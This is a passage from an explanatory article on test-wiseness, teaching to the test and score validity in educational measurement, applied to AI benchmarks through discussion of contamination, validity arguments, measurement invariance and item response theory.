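# Test-wiseness and teaching to the test as a model for AI benchmarks

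## How a test score can differ from the ability it stands for

Test-wiseness is the ability to use features of a test or the testing situation to score higher, apart from knowledge of the subject. Teaching to the test means shaping instruction around a particular test's content and the format of its questions. Both terms come from educational measurement, and both describe ways a student can do well on an exam without the understanding that examiners want to certify.

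An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks consist of multiple-choice or short-answer questions, and some take their questions directly from school and professional exams. A language model, a program that produces text after training on a very large body of writing, may therefore gain marks for the same wrong reasons as a student. Researchers disagree about how far the comparison holds. Some want benchmark makers to validate their work as test publishers do, some doubt that a test calibrated on people measures a machine at all, and others point out that preparing for a test can be a way of learning the subject.

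### Why schools took up objective tests

An objective test has a fixed key, so any two markers give the same mark. Practical needs did much to spread such tests. *Lessons From the Past*, a chapter on American testing that the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published in 1992, places the first standardised tests in the mid-nineteenth century. Written papers began to replace oral examinations at about the time when schools shifted from serving elites to educating the masses. The multiple-choice question followed in 1914, and the optical scanner automated marking in the 1950s. Newcomers who know only computerised testing might overlook how much the scanner changed practice, according to NCME's *Educational Measurement* (2026), the handbook of the American professional body for the field.

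Objective questions are also quick to answer. A one-hour paper has room for fifty to seventy-five multiple-choice items (single questions or tasks), against perhaps four to six essay questions, so a multiple-choice paper can cover much more of a syllabus, though still not all of it. School chemistry contains far more possible questions than any paper can hold, so a score is an estimate from a sample. A student who could answer 70 per cent of all the possible questions would usually get between 61 and 79 right on a hundred drawn at random.

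Besides a good sample, that estimate requires the student to reach the sampled answers the same way she would reach all the others, without having prepared for those hundred in particular.

### Construct, validity and two threats

A test's construct is the ability or knowledge its makers set out to measure. A score of 34 out of 50 on a reading test, for example, is meant to reflect the construct of reading comprehension. Validity is how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of the score. Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the meaning of the scores, not of the test. Scores from the same test can therefore be valid for one use but not for another. Scores on a weekly vocabulary quiz may be good evidence of which words a class has learned but poor evidence of who could follow a university lecture.

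Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, named two major threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, which means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct. A writing exam that consists only of questions on grammar and punctuation has this problem, since nobody who takes it has to write a paragraph. A programming benchmark that consists only of short, self-contained functions also has it, because it leaves out the work of finding a bug in a large body of other people's code.

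The other threat, construct-irrelevant variance, is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. It can raise or lower scores. Poor readers score below their knowledge of chemistry when a chemistry paper is written in difficult prose, and pupils who already know a reading passage well score above their reading skill. Benchmarks can have both errors too. A model that writes the right answer in a sentence loses the mark if the scoring program accepts only a single letter. If the right option is usually the longest, a model that tends to choose long options gains marks on questions it could not otherwise answer.

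Messick called this variance "reliable" because, unlike luck in guessing, it doesn't even out over many questions. If a question writer tends to make the correct option the longest, test-takers who pick long options benefit each time, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't remove the advantage.

In Messick's view, both threats operate in every assessment, and people can reasonably dispute what counts as irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be a nuisance in a test of mathematical knowledge, yet the American mathematics teachers' council counted it as part of a broader construct, "mathematical power". The single-letter rule is similarly hard to classify, because following format instructions has little to do with chemistry but is an important part of being a useful assistant. Nobody can separate the relevant differences from the irrelevant ones until a benchmark's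 makers state the construct they mean to measure. The distinction matters because a high score on a supposed measure of intelligence may be irrelevant or even misleading if the measure's construct validity is low, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences.

### What a test-wise student does

The standard definition of test-wiseness, from Millman, Bishop and Ebel (1965), is a person's "capacity to utilize the characteristics and formats of the test", or of the test-taking situation, to receive a high score (quoted in Tsuchihira, 2008, *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness and the English Listening Test Scores*). The three educational researchers added that this capacity is logically independent of knowledge of the subject.

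They divided it into six strategies. Four are useful whoever wrote the test:

- using time well, for instance by leaving slow questions until the end;
- avoiding errors, by reading the directions and checking answers;
- guessing whenever the scoring rule makes a guess worthwhile;
- reasoning from the options, for instance by rejecting two that imply each other when only one answer can be right.

The remaining two depend on the particular test or its author. A student can consider the author's intent and answer at the level of sophistication the author expected. She can also use cues, such as an author's habit of making the right option longer or more carefully qualified than the wrong ones.

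Tsuchihira reproduces items from a test of test-wiseness for learners of English, some of which can be answered from cues in the wording or by deduction. One item asks what Mr Brown's dismissal caused a union committee to do, and offers "complaint", "protest", "angry" and "dismissed". Only "protest" completes the sentence grammatically. Another asks why soldiers easily frightened certain tribesmen, and the options are that the tribesmen were not warlike, non-aggressive, peace-loving or unarmed. The first three mean much the same, which leaves "unarmed". The wording of that question also gives away the answer to a further item about the tribesmen, "threatened by soldiers".

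Tsuchihira gave this test and a TOEFL listening paper to Japanese university students and analysed the results of 67 of them. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.38, so differences in one accounted for about 15 per cent of the differences in the other. This is weak evidence that test-wiseness raised the listening marks, because the test of test-wiseness had low internal consistency (0.39, where 1 is perfect) and, as Tsuchihira acknowledges, students with better English may simply have understood its items better.

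Some parts of test-wiseness don't damage a score's meaning. A student who misreads the directions or runs out of time gets a mark below her knowledge, and teaching her to pace herself makes the mark more accurate. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, similarly say that scores held down by anxiety may become "validly higher" when preparation familiarises students with a format and calms them. Using cues in a question to find the answer can't be justified this way, and rules for writing test questions are meant to remove those cues.

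The 1965 outline counts deduction as part of test-wiseness, including eliminating options that one knows to be wrong. A student needs some knowledge of the subject to do that, so the strategy fits poorly with the outline's definition of test-wiseness as independent of subject knowledge.

### Seventy or eighty

Suppose a test has 100 items with four options each and no penalty for wrong answers. One student knows 60 of the answers and guesses blindly at the other 40. She can expect a quarter of those guesses to succeed:

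60 + (40 × 1/4) = 70

A test-wise student knows the same 60 answers, but on every remaining item he can rule out two of the wrong options. Half of his guesses should succeed:

60 + (40 × 1/2) = 80

A student who guesses blindly whenever they don't know the answer would have to know about 73 answers to expect a score of 80. The test-wise student's extra ten marks therefore look like knowledge of about thirteen more answers.

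Luck affects the comparison only a little. Each student's mark typically differs from its expected value by about three points, and the blind guesser equals or beats the other student roughly once in a hundred sittings. On a test of 1,000 such items, the typical error shrinks to about one percentage point, while the expected gap stays at ten.

The second student scores 80 however he ruled out his options, but his method affects how much of the gap is construct-irrelevant. If he noticed that two of the options did not fit the grammar of the question, the whole gap is. If he knew enough chemistry to see that two of the compounds could not exist, he had partial knowledge, and some of his extra marks reflect the construct.

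### Preparation, recall and cheating

Students use test-wiseness while taking a test, and much of it carries over to other tests. Teaching to the test happens beforehand and concerns one test in particular. A teacher who notices that quadratic equations always appear in the same layout on the exam may drill that layout and drop the topics that never come up. Her pupils learn some mathematics, though perhaps less than their marks suggest. AI developers teach to the test when they shape a system's training around a benchmark.

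Recall without understanding requires neither tricks nor special preparation. A pupil who can recite Newton's third law but cannot use it to explain why a rocket rises legitimately earns the mark on an item that asks for the law. The fault lies in the test, which underrepresents the construct. Cheating breaks the rules, for example by copying from a neighbour or getting the paper in advance. A reader cannot tell from a total score of 80 alone which of these contributed to it.

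Teaching to the test can be hard to distinguish from cheating. Campbell (2011), a reprint of a 1976 paper by the social scientist Donald Campbell, describes a case in Texarkana in which private contractors gave extra teaching to undereducated children and were paid according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to items on the final test. The contractors replied that they had done what was agreed, which was to raise scores on that one test. Most observers thought it a scandal. By Messick's account of validity, the contractors' defence fails because a score is one indicator of a construct and does not define it. Campbell added that people were still debating whether contractors might tutor pupils on similar items from other tests.

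Campbell concluded from cases like these that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. He offered this rule for the United States and described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. But he found the same pattern in Soviet factories, which made the largest nails when planners measured output by weight and the smallest when they measured it by number.

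His warning about schools was more specific. He allowed that achievement tests may be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence. But "when test scores become the goal of the teaching process", he wrote, they lose that value and distort the teaching. A rise in scores that exceeds the rise in ability is now called score inflation. AI developers have a similar incentive to make scores the goal, because they advertise new models by their benchmark results.

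### How a benchmark works, and how it leaks

Benchmark developers may write test items themselves, pay specialists to write them, copy them from past examinations and websites, or have a language model draft them. They attach an answer or a marking rule to each item and discard those that reviewers find faulty. Many then publish the whole set, including the answers, so that other researchers can repeat the measurement, whereas an examination board keeps its paper secret until the day of the exam.

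A program sends the model each benchmark item in a prompt that contains instructions and sometimes a few solved examples. Whoever runs the benchmark must also decide whether the model may reason at length before answering, use tools such as a search engine, or make several attempts. These choices can change the result, so two laboratories may report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark.

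Scoring depends on the kind of item. For multiple-choice items, the program may look for a letter in the model's reply and compare it with the key, or it may calculate the probability the model gives each option and treat the most probable as the answer. With the second method the model never leaves a blank, so it is always in the position of the guessing students above. For programming tasks, the program runs the model's code against a set of checks. Open-ended answers need a human marker, or another model with a marking guide. The score usually reported is the percentage of items correct, and blind guessing on four-option items averages 25%.

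Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items, answers or close copies in a model's training data. It can happen without bad intent. Developers train language models on more web text than anyone could read, and that text can easily include a benchmark posted on a public website, a research paper that prints sample items, a forum thread about the answers, or the old examination from which the benchmark's makers copied their questions. Developers can search the training text for long runs of words that match a benchmark and delete what they find, but the search may miss a paraphrase or a translation. An unpublished item can also leak when an outside tester sends it to a model over the internet, because the developer's computers receive it and the developer may later train on it.

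A contaminated item resembles Messick's familiar reading passage, or Texarkana if developers add the answers on purpose. Benchmark-adjacent training, which uses material that imitates a benchmark without containing its items, is closer to the tutoring on similar items that people were still debating in 1976. The effect of contamination on a score also varies, because a model trained on one copy of an item among trillions of words may retain nothing useful from it, while a model trained on many copies may reproduce the answer exactly. Finding an item in the training data therefore proves exposure, but the effect on the score has to be measured separately.

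## The view that benchmarks should be validated like educational tests

Contamination is one of several reasons a benchmark score may not support the conclusions people draw from it. Some researchers think educational measurement already has a remedy for all of them. In their view, anyone who makes a claim from a score should state the claim exactly, list what must be true for it to follow, and collect evidence on each point. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that machine-learning researchers tend to skip this work, going from a loose concept to a set of questions without settling what the concept covers.

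Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the view into a formula:

M ∧ A → I

M is the measurement, I is the inference someone wants to draw from it, and A is the set of assumptions that connect them, and each inference needs its own set.

### From a score to "general reasoning"

The measurement theorist Michael Kane developed a widely used way to build such arguments. As Kane (2013) describes it in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, a tester first sets out every inference that leads from the test answers to the final conclusion or decision, and then checks whether each inference holds.

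GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is a good test case. Specialists wrote the graduate-level questions and tried to make them "Google-proof", so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out that the AI company Anthropic has presented GPQA results as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. They checked increasingly broad claims against the evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 such questions correctly and its developer announces that the model is capable of general reasoning.

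Scoring turns the answers into the figure of 80 per cent. It requires a correct answer key and a marking program that reads replies properly. *Measuring what Matters*, the review of 445 articles mentioned earlier, found that 21.1 per cent of benchmarks required some answers in a structured data format such as JSON. The reviewers recommend testing that skill separately, so that nobody mistakes a formatting error for a failure of reasoning.

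Generalisation is the step from these 200 questions to all the questions that could have taken their place. If s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is an average over n questions, and it serves as an estimate of the expected value over the whole domain:

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n ≈ E[s]

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify the estimate. The questions must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be independent draws from a single domain, and there must be enough of them. With 200 questions and a score of 80 per cent, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 points, so the model's accuracy over the domain probably lies between 74 and 86 per cent.

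That range accounts only for random sampling error, and GPQA's questions are not a random sample of graduate science. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that the specialists may have left out relevant topics. Checking this would require a list of the domain's topics to compare the questions with.

Extrapolation is the inference from performance in the test's domain to performance elsewhere, for instance on written examinations or in research. The evidence for it comes from comparing scores with results on those other tasks. GPQA reports how well human specialists score, which offers a standard of comparison if the questions work the same way for people and machines (test theorists call this measurement invariance). It does not check whether its scores predict later performance. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest correlating the scores with real graduate examinations and following how models then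 do in scientific work.

Claims about general reasoning are harder to validate, because reasoning is a construct that nobody can observe directly. A tester would have to show that the questions reflect the component skills of reasoning (structural validity), that the scores agree with those from other reasoning tests (convergent validity), and that they don't simply measure something else, such as memory for facts (discriminant validity). For GPQA, the evidence for all three was missing or unclear. Non-specialists who attempted its questions could use Google, which helps to separate reasoning from looking things up, but they had a time limit, so some of their errors may be due to haste.

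The last step, from the construct to a use, needs evidence about what happens when people act on the score. A school-readiness test may accurately predict which children will struggle and still be a poor reason to hold them back a year. To defend that use, a school would have to show that low scorers who wait do better than they would have without waiting. The EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, a classification that brings heavier obligations for its developer. A regulator who relied on GPQA for this decision would need evidence that models with high scores are more dangerous.

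Educational researchers disagree about whether this last step belongs to validity. The American professional standards define validity to include both interpretation and use, and Shepard (2016) defends that wording because it treats them as one idea. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that the two are incompatible concerns and that combining them has held back validation in practice. Cizek's division suits benchmarks in one respect, since the people who write a benchmark seldom control how companies and regulators later use it.

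### Matching the evidence to the claim

Few developers could carry out all of these checks for every claim. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore require more evidence the further a claim goes beyond what was measured. They distinguish constructs from criteria, which are directly measurable things such as accuracy on the exercises in a particular algebra textbook.

When a claim is only about what the benchmark directly measures, it is enough to check that the questions cover the relevant content and that the result holds in other settings. For example, existing evidence gives fairly good support to the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in GPQA's three sciences.

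A claim about a different criterion, such as accuracy on another kind of problem, also needs evidence that benchmark scores predict it. If models' accuracy on International Mathematical Olympiad problems reliably predicted their accuracy on textbook linear algebra, a company could use Olympiad scores to choose a model for linear algebra, even if nobody agreed on what "mathematical reasoning" means.

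Without evidence that a benchmark score predicts performance on a task, a developer needs a much longer argument based on constructs. To use GPQA scores to support a claim about medical diagnosis, the developer would have to show that GPQA measures scientific reasoning, that scientific reasoning is related to medical reasoning, and that medical reasoning produces correct diagnoses. A mistake in any of these steps would undermine the conclusion.

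Wallach and colleagues recommend starting from the concept and designing an instrument to measure it. Salaudeen and colleagues also allow the reverse order, in which a researcher takes an existing benchmark and asks which claims it can support. The reverse order is more practical because hundreds of benchmarks already exist, and the people who make claims from them often didn't build them. It also allows a flawed benchmark to be used for a narrower claim.

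In their view, how much support a claim needs depends on the possible harm as well as the distance. Claims about reasoning for medical triage need strict conditions and independent replication, while claims about reasoning in puzzle games can rest on much less.

### What 445 benchmarks offered as evidence

*Measuring what Matters* shows how much of this evidence benchmark makers usually provide. The review began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" reduced these to 2,189, and the language model GPT-4o mini screened them down to 522. Twenty-nine specialists then kept the 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark and reported results for language models. One specialist per paper recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the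 claims based on it.

| What the specialists looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| A widely agreed definition (among those with a definition) | 52.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Some items from human exams or other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Items taken only from readily available datasets | 12.3% |
| Any random sampling of items | 17.1% |
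| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 53.4% |

These figures are approximate. A second specialist independently coded 46 of the papers, and agreement was only moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without submitting them to a conference.

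Many rankings are doubtful because too few statistics are reported with the results. If two models score 80 and 84 per cent on 200 questions and their errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is nearly four points, so chance could easily produce the gap. Benchmarks made from existing exams can also be a poor test of some abilities. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic manageable, so its questions are a poor test of how a model handles awkward numbers.

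The reviewers make eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

- define what the benchmark is meant to measure;
- measure that and nothing else;
- choose items that represent the whole task;
- acknowledge the limits of reused data;
- prepare for contamination;
- compare models with statistical methods;
- analyse the errors that models make;
- justify the benchmark's validity.

They apply these to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics word problems. Its makers wanted to test reasoning, so they gave their own model a calculator to keep arithmetic errors from lowering its score. The reviewers would instead let every model answer with an expression for the scoring program to evaluate. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more cautious about inferring logical reasoning ability from those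 scores, and the same kind of inference is a problem for GPQA.

### Three accounts of what a construct is

The leap is hard to justify partly because theorists disagree about what it would mean to measure reasoning. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three positions from psychology.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom argues that a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists in the test-taker and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben objects that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. Defenders of Borsboom's view could point to research that traces a model's behaviour to its internal components, but that research has mostly succeeded on narrow questions, such as how a model adds numbers or represents Paris.

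Messick and Kane hold the inferential account, which underlies the steps applied to GPQA above. It requires good support for whatever people infer from a score but leaves open whether the construct exists. Freiesleben objects that it offers little help in deciding what reasoning is. A tester can follow Kane's steps carefully and still have no principled way to choose which other tests the scores should agree with.

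Freiesleben prefers the nomological account, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. They defined a construct by its place in a network of expected relations to other constructs and to observable results. On this account, "reasoning" means roughly whatever relates to memory, knowledge and particular tasks as a good theory of reasoning predicts.

A researcher building a reasoning benchmark this way would start with the network. Freiesleben suggests borrowing the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which treats reasoning as a combination of narrower tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The researcher would then write and validate a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and compare many models. Reasoning scores should rise with working-memory scores and be unrelated to emotional-intelligence scores.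 If the results don't fit this pattern, the researcher must change either the benchmarks or the network.

That choice may come up soon, because some studies suggest that language models reason well but have poor working memory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since benchmark design is still immature. This policy carries the risk that no result from a machine could ever count against a theory of human abilities. Freiesleben accepts, however, that the right network for language models may differ from the human one.

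The accounts conflict less in practice than in principle. Kane accepted that claims about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network, so a benchmark maker can use his steps for the whole argument and a network for the part about the construct.

### Separating ability from model size

A network of correlations can also mislead if one outside factor raises all the scores. Larger language models tend to do better at almost everything, so two benchmarks may correlate because both reflect size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford master's thesis, tries to address this problem.

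Psychologists commonly use a latent factor model, which explains a set of scores x by a few hidden abilities f:

x = Lf + e

L records how strongly each ability affects each score, and e is measurement error, such as the effect of a confusingly worded prompt. This model has no place for size. Computer scientists have instead used scaling laws, which predict performance from size or from a summary of other benchmark scores, but the summary method leaves no room for measurement error. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" keeps the equation above and adds that each ability depends partly on the logarithm of n, the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the language model:

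f = w log n + ε

Here w is the strength of size's effect, and ε is whatever size does not explain. Kearns also assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve that rises from the level of blind guessing towards 100 per cent.

Kearns fitted the statistical models to the results of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 sets of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles and sarcasm detection. The ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance. Scores on this factor rose with language model size, and Kearns takes it to be a stand-in for size. The structured model produced three sizeable factors, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent, and Kearns interprets them as distinct capabilities.

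Accounting for size probably did not produce this change. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three main factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the curve seems to have split up the dominant factor. All three factors in the structured model also still rise with size.

Its other advantages are modest. Adding size improved the two statistics that penalise a model for complexity, but slightly worsened the measures of overall fit. Kearns also tested how well the model predicted the top fifth of scores on a set of tasks left out of the original fit. Its error was lower than the scaling-law method's on 12 of the 19 sets, and its average error was 1.16 against 1.47, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70 per cent of the gap in the averages comes from a single set of tasks.

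A simpler calculation in the thesis is more informative. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 once Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicts. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between tasks, but much of the agreement remains after this correction. Researchers should make the same correction before citing a correlation between two reasoning benchmarks as convergent evidence.

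### The cost of a validity argument

One objection to validating benchmarks like educational tests is that it costs too much and that schools rarely finish validating their own tests. Psychologists are still working on the validity of intelligence tests after more than a century. Benchmarks also become outdated much faster than school tests. The leaderboard that supplied Kearns's data stopped taking submissions in March 2025 because its six benchmarks did not assess the reasoning and independent task-solving of newer models. A validation study that took several years could easily end after everyone had stopped using the benchmark.

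Defenders reply that an unfinished argument is still useful if it shows where the gaps are. The Center for Assessment's *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice* describes the difficulty of validating working test programmes as "not insurmountable". Its example is the testing organisation Cognia, which uses a "validity scorecard" to summarise the evidence collected so far and rate how well that evidence supports each intended use. *Measuring what Matters* similarly doesn't expect a benchmark to meet every item on its checklist, but asks the benchmark's makers to explain the ones they skip. Some of the work is also easier with language models than with people. Freiesleben notes that it is hard to test the same people on many different abilities, while a language model can easily take another benchmark.

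The easiest option is to claim less about what scores mean. Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, draw on Kane and Messick and state that their scores reflect performance and not underlying competence. Even that claim requires questions that match the American science standards on which they based the benchmark. A language model wrote the questions and three others checked them, but a former science teacher who reviewed them found that they matched the standards imperfectly. Limiting a claim consistently is also difficult, since the paper's title still refers to "understanding" rather than performance.

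## The view that tests calibrated on people do not measure machines

A validity argument for a school examination, however complete, covers only the kind of people the examination was designed for. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, therefore object to treating a language model's score on a human test as a measure of the trait the test measures in people. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead, because a robot has no pulse.

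### An instrument for a particular population

The makers of a psychological test begin with a theory of a trait. They write items that should reflect it, try them on a sample of the people they want to test, and keep the items whose answers vary together as the theory predicts. Sühr and colleagues use the example of a personality questionnaire for English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. Its items were kept because they worked for such adults. Someone outside that group would also get a score, but it might not mean the same thing. For this reason, nobody would assess young children with the SAT, an American university entrance test.

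A language model differs from those adults more than a child does. Its answers may not depend on the trait in the same way. The trait may also take another form in a machine, or not exist there.

Exams also rely on assumptions about the people who take them. A bar exam can be fairly short because people who pass it usually have many abilities it never tests, such as knowing not to cite nonexistent cases. A language model may pass without having those abilities. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom an American judge sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by an AI system. A model may also define a concept correctly and then misapply it in a way people rarely do, which some researchers call Potemkin understanding.

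Similar average scores do little to answer this objection. On the questionnaire's five-point scale, average trait scores in one human sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. Some items are reverse-keyed, so agreeing with "is talkative" raises a person's extraversion score and agreeing with "is quiet" lowers it. A model that answers "agree a little" to everything gets 4 on the first item and 2 on the second. Its average of 3 is within the range of the human averages, but its answers contain no information about extraversion.

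### What must stay the same across groups

Sühr and colleagues state the requirement with the latent factor model described earlier, written for one item, i, and one trait, with an intercept added:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

X_i is the score on the item, for example 4 for "agree a little", and ξ is the trait. The loading, λ_i, is how much the score rises when the trait rises by one unit. An item with a loading near zero barely measures the trait. The intercept, α_i, is the expected score for someone whose trait level is zero, and it is higher for statements that nearly everyone endorses. The last term, ε_i, is again measurement error.

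Measurement invariance means that test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same chances of each answer, whatever group they belong to. In the definition that Sühr and colleagues take from Meredith (1993), F is the distribution of the answers X, y is a level of the trait, and g is a group:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Once an analyst knows a test-taker's trait level, knowing whether the test-taker is a person or a model should not improve predictions of the answers. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings, which is not enough for comparing averages. If every intercept were half a point higher for models than for people, a model would outscore a person with the same trait level by half a point per item.

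### GPT-4 takes a personality test

Sühr and colleagues illustrated a failure of invariance with the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, and its loadings on the other four traits were all below 0.3, a common threshold. When they gave the 60-item questionnaire 100 times to a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, the item's loading on open-mindedness was only 0.25, about the same size as its loadings on neuroticism (0.24) and conscientiousness (−0.21). Open-mindedness therefore explained 36 per cent of the variation in people's answers to the item but about 6 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's, shares found by squaring the loadings.

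This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human figure describes differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 figure describes differences between repeated answers from one model. If one person took a good test 100 times, their answers would vary mostly through carelessness and mood, so the loadings could also be low. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 18 items, so the analysis had to leave them out. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable, but report that earlier experiments that created variation in other ways, such as by assigning the model different personas, also failed to find invariance.

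Better evidence comes from comparing many different models. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models with large human samples on 29 questionnaires. Among people, average scores on the ordinary and reverse-keyed items had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82, as expected when agreeing with one statement means disagreeing with its opposite. Among models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81. Models that agreed more strongly that they were talkative, for example, would also tend to agree more strongly that they were quiet. This response bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation among models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent among people.

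The scores also fail to predict behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The models' scores did not match their behaviour in practical tasks, and some correlations between the two were negative.

### From personality to knowledge

None of this shows that a chemistry examination fails in the same way. A habit of agreeing cannot produce the right answer to a chemistry question, and Sühr and colleagues do not compare loadings for a test of knowledge or skill. Their argument is about traits, so a developer who claims only that a model answered 80 per cent of certain questions correctly does not need to show invariance.

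The most direct evidence on school subjects comes from Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*. They gave 18 models 549 questions on reading, history and economics from an American national assessment, and 504 reading questions from Cambridge tests for learners of English. They correlated the probability that a model assigned to the right option with the share of students who chose it. If the same things make a question hard for models and students, the correlation should be high. The highest correlations, on the easiest Cambridge papers, ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models, and most others were lower. In a second analysis, some models were significantly more confident on the fourth-grade history questions that children found harder.

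Part of the weakness may be a ceiling effect. A large model can answer most fourth-grade questions, so its probabilities bunch near one, and the small differences that remain may have little to do with difficulty.

Other studies find more similarity between people and models. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), researchers showed people and six reasoning models pairs of offensive posts and asked them to choose one from each pair. The pairs that took people longest also drew the longest written reasoning from the models, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.93. But the choices had no right answer, so the result concerns effort and not errors. In *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (2024), three models did worse in mathematics and natural sciences than in other subjects on Brazil's university entrance exam, as Brazilian students do. The researchers thought it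 unrealistic to assume that the causes were the same.

*The Shared Word* (2026) also compared models with people, using 200 Dutch word puzzles and three human judgements of each. Models generally did better on puzzles that more of the human judges had solved. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 per cent of the 43 puzzles that all three had missed. That could mean that different things are hard for machines, or only that GPT-5.6 Sol is much better at word puzzles than the judges. Telling these explanations apart requires a way to separate the test-taker's ability from the item's difficulty.

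### Item response theory

Item response theory does this by placing both on one scale. Its three-parameter version gives the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The guessing parameter, c, is the success rate of someone with almost no ability, often about 0.25 when there are four options. Discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty. A program estimates all these values together from a table of right and wrong answers. The scale has no natural zero, so analysts often set average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Simpler versions leave out c or assume all items discriminate equally.

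Examiners can use the estimates to compare students who sat different papers. They can also run an adaptive test, which gives each student the items most informative at her estimated level. Without guessing, an item's information is a²P(1 − P), which is highest when she has an even chance of getting it right.

All this depends on the item parameters being right for whoever takes the test. Suppose a test has two kinds of four-option item, all with a = 1 and c = 0.25. One kind asks for obscure dates. The other describes a room and asks what a person in one corner could see. For people the dates are hard (b = 1) and the rooms are easy (b = −1), while for models it is the other way round. A person and a model who are each average for their own group can expect these results:

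| | Dates | Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 45% | 80% |
| Average model | 80% | 45% |

On a test with equal numbers of date and room items, the person and the model each score 62.5 per cent. If 80 of the 100 items are dates, the person scores 52 and the model 73, and if 80 are rooms, the scores are reversed. We can't say which is more able without specifying the mix of items.

Scoring the model with the human parameters makes the problem worse. On a paper with only date questions, the model's 80 per cent implies an ability of 2, above about 98 per cent of people. On a paper with only room questions, its 45 per cent implies an ability of −2, below about 98 per cent of people. An adaptive test could push the model's estimated ability towards either extreme, depending on its first few answers.

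Real items rarely swap difficulties so neatly, and some mismatches are harmless. If every item were easier for models by the same amount, their order of difficulty would stay the same and a single adjustment to the scale would correct the scores. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports both kinds of error. Ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 items from a Brazilian national test, an error that a shift in the scale might partly correct. In another case, model-based estimates of difficulty had a typical error of 1.90 on a scale from −2 to 2. If the true difficulties were spread evenly across that scale, rating every item as average would have given an error of about 1.15.

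### Calibrating the items on models

The natural reply to Sühr and colleagues is to discard the human parameters and estimate new ones from models' answers. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues did this in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), using the results of 102 models on six benchmarks. They then gave adaptive tests to six other models at dozens of points during training, and checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that targets the same ability.

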